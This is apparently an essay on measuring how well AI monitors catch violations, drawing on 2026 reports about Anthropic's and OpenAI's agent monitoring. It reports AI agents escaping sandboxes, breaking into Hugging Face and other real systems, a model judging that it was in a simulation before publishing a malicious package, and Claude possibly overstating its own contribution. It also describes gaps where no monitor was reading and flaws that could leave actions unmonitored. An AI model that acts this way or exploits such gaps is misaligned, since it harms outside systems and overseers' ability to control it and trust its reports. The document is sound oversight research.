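Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers has the best evidence behind it, because several experiments show that people's labels move towards the ones they see. Hiding it may slow reviewers down, but is worth the possible delay when measuring a monitor. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer when they couldn't see a model's labels, and agreement fell only slightly. But that test began with just 40 short texts, and in the much larger experiment with 410 annotators, showing suggestions saved no time.

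Reviewers can see the AI's verdict once the company has recorded their own label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this method to annotate what texts reveal about their writers, and the model's labels revealed details that people had overlooked. One annotator, for example, had missed that "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggested the speaker was vegetarian. A company using this method should keep the original labels and report how often reviewers changed them. Otherwise, it can't tell how many of the final labels the AI influenced.

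It also makes sense to require the same effort for every label. Reviewers could cite the relevant part of the transcript whether they pass or fail it, so that passing isn't easier. Beck and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but their experiment supports the reasoning behind it.

Planted violations are useful even if they don't make reviewers more attentive, because they measure how often reviewers catch violations. If reviewers catch 16 of 20, their recall is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94%. If they catch 80 of 100, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. The company can use the measured recall to adjust its estimate of how many violations the monitor missed, if the planted cases are about as hard to spot as real ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted case could also get a break, a different task or more training.

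Having several people label each item helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In the fact-checking study, individuals were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences probably misled many people at once, so reviewers have correlated errors too.

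Two separate readings can still give a rough estimate of how many violations both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 real violations, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the violations the first found. If the second also found two thirds of all the violations, there were about 15 in total. The combined lists contain 14, so both reviewers missed about one. This estimate will be too low if both tend to overlook the same subtle cases.

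Mitchell and colleagues sensibly recommend breaks, shorter shifts and rotation between tasks to reduce fatigue, but they don't test these measures on people who review agent transcripts. A company could do so by comparing how many planted violations reviewers catch at the start and end of a shift. It should limit the length of the shift rather than the time for each transcript, since rushing is likely to make mistakes worse.

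AI assistance can help reviewers if it points them to evidence without suggesting an answer. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of assistance on the sentences that the AI was least sure about. Search results and selected quotations helped reviewers when the AI was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Showing the AI's labels and confidence made reviewers rely on it too much. But as reviewers gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that suggested an answer became harmful. A company should therefore keep testing whether its assistant helps.

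Giving people arguments for both possible answers is less promising, since it didn't improve overall accuracy in *Confirmation bias* (2025). People who saw both arguments did better when the model's own guess was wrong, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation.

In transcripts, an assistant could highlight commands that changed files or opened network connections. But the assistant has to judge what to highlight, and if it is built on the same model as the monitor, it may leave out the step that the monitor missed. A simple program that marks every such command avoids some of this risk. Reviewers should also read some transcripts without highlights, so the company can see which violations the assistant causes reviewers to miss.

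## What AI companies report and what outside reviewers found

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how they monitor their own agents. Outsiders can't sample and relabel these companies' transcripts, so they have to work out what they can conclude from the published figures. In 2026 a few outside reviewers gained access to the companies' systems. Some of the most serious problems revealed that year involved activity that no monitor was reading.

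### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out. It analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate offline system examines agents' work afterwards, partly to catch problems that develop gradually across several agents. It sends about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent go to human reviewers.

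The block rate and the flag rate don't measure recall, the share of bad items that a monitor catches. Suppose that 20,000 of the 21,000 blocks were justified. The online monitor's recall was 91% if it let another 2,000 bad decisions through, but only 10% if it let 180,000 through. The block rate would be one in 47,000 in both cases. To distinguish them, people would have to label a large sample of the decisions that the monitor allowed, because even with 180,000 misses, a random sample of 10,000 would include only about two.

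Without human re-annotation of a sample, people will still notice some errors, but mostly the less dangerous kind. An employee may ask why an agent is stuck after the monitor blocks a harmless action, but if the monitor allows a harmful one, the work continues and nobody has a reason to check.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says the offline system flags one to two transcripts per 1,000. If that rate and the weekly figure cover the same transcripts, the system reads between 50 million and 100 million a week, and people see about 50 of them, or one in every one to two million. At ten minutes each, those 50 take about eight hours to read, though urgent cases probably take longer.

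Those 50 transcripts are a poor sample for measuring the system's accuracy because models selected them as the most serious cases. They can't show how many of the 100,000 flags were correct or what the system missed. Measuring that requires people to label random samples of both the flagged transcripts that no person reviewed and the transcripts the system didn't flag.

It is better to start with the flagged group, because it is much smaller and already looks suspicious. If people read 400 flagged transcripts and found 4 that should have reached a person, the estimated total for the group would be about 1,000 a week, with a 95% range of roughly 270 to 2,500. The reading would take about 67 hours. A sample of the unflagged group reveals much less because the group is so large. If people read 2,000 unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong, up to 0.15% could still be bad, which is 75,000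 to 150,000 transcripts a week. Anthropic would have to rely mainly on planted violations to learn about rare faults in that group.

### Claude's ratings of its own contribution

Anthropic also uses AI to measure how much of its research is done by AI. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, ranging from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint, 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

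Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, so Claude was the main judge of how much Claude led. Business Today reports that Anthropic lists the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the challenges, along with the lack of standard methods. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic says other companies could reproduce the index, with third parties validating it.

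The index is most sensitive to errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4. More than 64% of the work was at AL3, and raters could reasonably disagree about where "large portions" of a task becomes "most" of it, or where close direction becomes supervision. If a slightly more generous rater moved one in ten AL3 tasks up to AL4, the index would rise from 26% to more than 32%.

Employees can check the ratings by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing Claude's answers. To judge the 26%, a reader needs to know who these employees were, how many tasks they rated, how often they agreed with Claude and with one another, and how large a change Anthropic would treat as drift. The news reports by Mint and Business Today don't include any of this.

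Suppose employees rate 400 tasks, of which Claude put 104 (26%) at AL4. They agree on 84 of those and also put 12 tasks at AL4 that Claude had rated lower, for a total of 96. The corrected index is then 24%, give or take about 2.8 percentage points. Claude's overstatement of 2 points would hardly change the overall picture. To detect drift, Anthropic would repeat the exercise and see whether the gap had grown. With 400 tasks in each round, the gap would have to change by about 4 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

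If a newer version of Claude now does the rating, the rise since February needs a separate check, because a new model can rate the same records differently. Anthropic could have the current model rate February's records again. If it still rated about 1% of that work AL4, the change of model couldn't explain the increase.

The records may have changed too. As employees get used to agents, they may stop mentioning which parts of a job an agent did. And if agents write some of the records, Claude will be rating its own account of its work.

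METR has published evidence that doesn't depend on Claude's ratings. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This supports the view that Claude's contribution has grown a lot, but it can't confirm the 26%, because benchmark scores don't show who led the work on the models.

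The same investigation gives a reason for caution about employees' ratings. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress, because speeding up each person's tasks may not speed up the whole company as much. But the estimate comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it is hard to judge how long a task would have taken without help.

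Employees may also misjudge how much Claude led their own projects. Someone who wants credit for an idea might rate Claude's part too low, and an enthusiast might rate it too high. Anthropic should therefore also get a rating from at least one person who didn't work on the task.

### Checking a classifier against automatic records

Researchers can also check a model's labels against telemetry, the data that software records automatically. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A model read each transcript and sorted the session into one of nine kinds of work, such as building something new or fixing something broken. The researchers compared these labels with telemetry that included whether each session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90%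 of the sessions the model labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes.

The telemetry is a useful check because it doesn't come from a language model and can't share a model's blind spots. But the 90% figure measures only precision, and only for a broad group of labels. It doesn't measure how many coding sessions the model put in the wrong category, and a count of changed lines can't distinguish fixing old code from building something new.

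The researchers also had models judge whether each session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if a model judged that the user had achieved their goal and there was at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests. Of the sessions where the user seemed to be a novice, 15% met this standard, while 77% were at least a partial success on the model's judgment alone. Much of this gap is expected, because partial success is a lower bar and some useful work leaves no hard sign. The check for hard signs isn't fully independent, because a model also reads the transcript to find them.

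Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a strong reference model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistakes. It also warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. That would be a serious problem for re-annotation, because monitors read similar transcripts.

The length of sessions mainly makes human labelling more expensive. A typical session has about four turns, and Claude writes about 2,400 words in each, so reading a session takes about 40 minutes. Labelling 300 sessions would take 200 hours, which a large AI company can afford. The complexity of sessions is a harder problem, and asking reviewers narrower questions is one way to reduce it. A reviewer who can't tell whether a long session succeeded overall may still be able to tell who chose the approach, or whether the agent opened a system outside its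 task.

Telemetry could also help test the automation index. Claude took about 8 actions after each prompt when users kept control of how the work was done, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. A model judged who had made each decision, so this pattern also needs checking. Work that Claude rates AL4 should likewise show long stretches of activity between human prompts. If it often didn't, Anthropic would have reason to doubt the ratings even before anyone read the records.

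### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, which investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents.

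OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through the layered monitoring system it described on 29 October. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the original incident, the breach of Hugging Face came more than 30 hours after that point. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes OpenAI's view that its responders would have had time to interrupt the activity "well before our models were able to access external services".

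Diario TI points out that OpenAI carried out this reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, so its engineers knew what the monitors had to find. A single success is also weak evidence that the system catches most such incidents, because one that catches only half of them would pass this test half the time.

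The 30-minute figure cannot be interpreted without the number of false alarms, because a system that raised an alarm every half hour, whatever the agents were doing, would have done just as well. A recording also cannot show what would have happened after the alert. Responders might have stopped the agents at once or spent hours deciding whether the alert was real.

A fairer test would use incidents that the people who built the system hadn't seen. In July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its own models. OpenAI could run its monitors on those transcripts, and Anthropic could run its monitors on OpenAI's. An outside reviewer could hold the transcripts, mix them with harmless ones, and count the misses and false alarms. The companies would have to agree on how to protect confidential material, but the reviewer wouldn't need to publish the transcripts.

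The September escape through the DNS fault is better evidence in one respect, because the monitors caught it within 15 minutes during live training. Business Today notes that this let the team investigate while the run was still under way. But the case is on record as a success because the monitors flagged it, and any escapes they missed may never have come to light. Even a long list of detections therefore can't show what share of escapes the monitors catch.

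According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks misalignment flags across training steps to spot new kinds of misbehaviour and help decide whether to continue or change the training. A fall in flags doesn't by itself show that behaviour has improved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also tests how easy its models are to monitor, both during training and before deployment, which should help it interpret such a fall. Relabelling unflagged transcripts from the beginning and end of a training run would be a more direct test.

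OpenAI found that models with a strong tendency to reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It calls this somewhat surprising, since people usually expect models to behave better when tested. The models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. The finding concerns agents, not monitors, but it is a reason to measure the difference between tests and real use for monitors too, instead of assuming its direction.

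### Activity that no monitor was reading

Diario TI reports that the July incident began in cybersecurity evaluations where OpenAI hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, so the monitors didn't misjudge the transcripts. Anthropic had a similar gap. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the review found six runs, from three incidents, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest incident was in April.

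| Incident | Were the usual monitors running? | How the company learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | No | A later review of 141,006 runs |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No, not those for misaligned behaviour | An investigation after the attack |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Yes | An alert within 15 minutes |

Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. Like OpenAI's replay, this is a company's own judgment about incidents it already knew about. Still, one transcript contained a warning sign that a monitor might have caught. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning whether publishing a malicious software package would be a real attack, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, and fifteen real systems later ran the package.

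If people had read a random sample of 2,000 of the 141,006 runs, they would have had only about an 8% chance of seeing any of these six. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 55,000. Anthropic instead searched every run where the model might have reached the internet. A targeted search makes sense when a company has a good idea of where the danger lies, but this one found runs that went back more than three months.

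A monitor's recall covers only the activity it reads. Suppose monitors read 95% of what a company's agents do and catch 90% of the violations there. If violations are equally common in the remaining 5%, the company catches about 86% of all violations. If half of all violations occur in that 5%, it catches only 45%. Unmonitored evaluations of hacking skills are a likely place for violations to cluster, because they have powerful models try to break into systems.

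OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. The Tribune reports that it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations for models that match or exceed GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent. For other models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most workloads. The model behind the July incident may have belonged to this second group. However, SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's August rules require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and the July model would probably qualify. In November, OpenAI said that it also monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

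A company may believe that it monitors an agent's actions when it doesn't. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times article *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. They also found a weakness in the limits on what Codex agents could do with their users' permissions.

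OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes. Their findings describe the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it during the review, so the findings may not hold for the system it described in October. In three weeks, the two outside groups found serious flaws that OpenAI's own staff either hadn't found or hadn't fixed.

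Such flaws also affect re-annotation. If a company draws its sample from the monitor's own log, reviewers won't see actions missing from that log. The company should draw the sample from a record that the monitor doesn't produce, such as network traffic logs or records of computing time. It can then calculate what share of the recorded activity the monitor read.

### Alerts that people didn't act on

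A correct alert does not prevent harm if nobody responds to it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses OpenAI's technical report to describe several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. One was a cybersecurity monitoring tool's alert about suspicious activity on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. This alert would count as a success in a calculation of the tool's recall.

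OpenAI has since set a deadline for responding. Under the August rules, SecurityWeek reports, high-priority alerts immediately page the security and research teams. If responders can't conclusively prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the activity. This default is sensible because the agent no longer keeps running when an overworked responder can't reach a conclusion.

The rule may also create pressure to dismiss alerts. Pausing a large training run is expensive, and a responder with a few minutes left could settle for a plausible innocent explanation. OpenAI could test for this by having a second person relabel a random sample of dismissed alerts without seeing the original decisions. If the second person often disagreed, especially about alerts dismissed just before the deadline, the company would know that responders needed more time or more staff.

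Speed also depends on how often the monitors run. NDTV Profit reports that in frontier training runs and internal Codex use, the reviewer model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. A turn can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. With the deadline for responders added, about an hour could pass between a harmful action and a pause, plus the time the automated investigation takes. Anthropic's online monitor avoids that delay, but it must produce a result within seconds, possibly before there is enough evidence of a plan to recognise it.

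More thorough checking also takes more computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring layer uses roughly 20% as much as the activity it monitors. Human re-annotation is cheap by comparison. Paying four people to read transcripts full time is a negligible expense for a company that spends billions on computing, so cost is not a good reason to leave it out.

### What outside reviewers concluded about risk

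METR has also reviewed companies' arguments that their models are unlikely to cause serious harm. In March 2026 it assessed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave the reviewers an unredacted version of the report and other material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally represented the evidence clearly, but identified places where more analysis would improve it.

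METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) asked more broadly whether the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring.

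This reassurance is limited because it depends heavily on what the agents of early 2026 were unable to do, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months as the models improved. A company whose agents can't do much harm may face little risk even if its monitors are poor. As the agents become more capable, the same monitors have to prevent more of the harm, and a past finding of low risk does not show that they will.

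In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi says that METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and questioned its methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. These judgments are compatible, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But a company that uses a weak method while the risk is low may not notice when the risk rises. Measuring the monitors' recall now would therefore be useful, even if few agents can currently exploit what the monitors miss.

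Outside investigators also have more material than they can read. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need almost 600 hours to read them all. Investigators of an incident this size will be tempted to have AI sort and summarise the record. Their findings would then depend partly on a model that may share the agents' blind spots.

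Quotations reduce this problem because readers can compare an investigator's interpretation with what the agents wrote. METR's report on the incident quotes the agents' reasoning, while OpenAI's quotes almost none of it. But quotations don't show what an AI reader left out. To test for omissions, investigators could read a random sample of the messages the AI judged unimportant and publish how many mattered.

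How much reviewers can tell the public depends on their agreement with the company. After the pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Both groups said they expected more transparency in the future. A company has good reasons to keep an unpatched vulnerability secret, but its monitors' miss rate is much less sensitive and would be far more useful to the public.

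Anthropic has since agreed to more open terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish assessments without prior approval, with limited redactions for things like customer data and some details of model architecture.

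Even limited redactions can affect what a reviewer is able to report. METR wrote its November report on the pace of Anthropic's research under a separate arrangement, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for this work, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models. A reviewer in that position may hesitate to publish something that would keep it from being invited back.

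Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor the measurements it published in September. The evaluators could draw their own random samples of the transcripts that the offline system didn't flag and of the work Claude rated for the automation index, then label both without seeing the models' answers. If they also chose when to do this, Anthropic couldn't prepare for it. They would need to publish only how many items they read, how they chose them, and how often they disagreed with the AI. Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal customer data or the design of its models.
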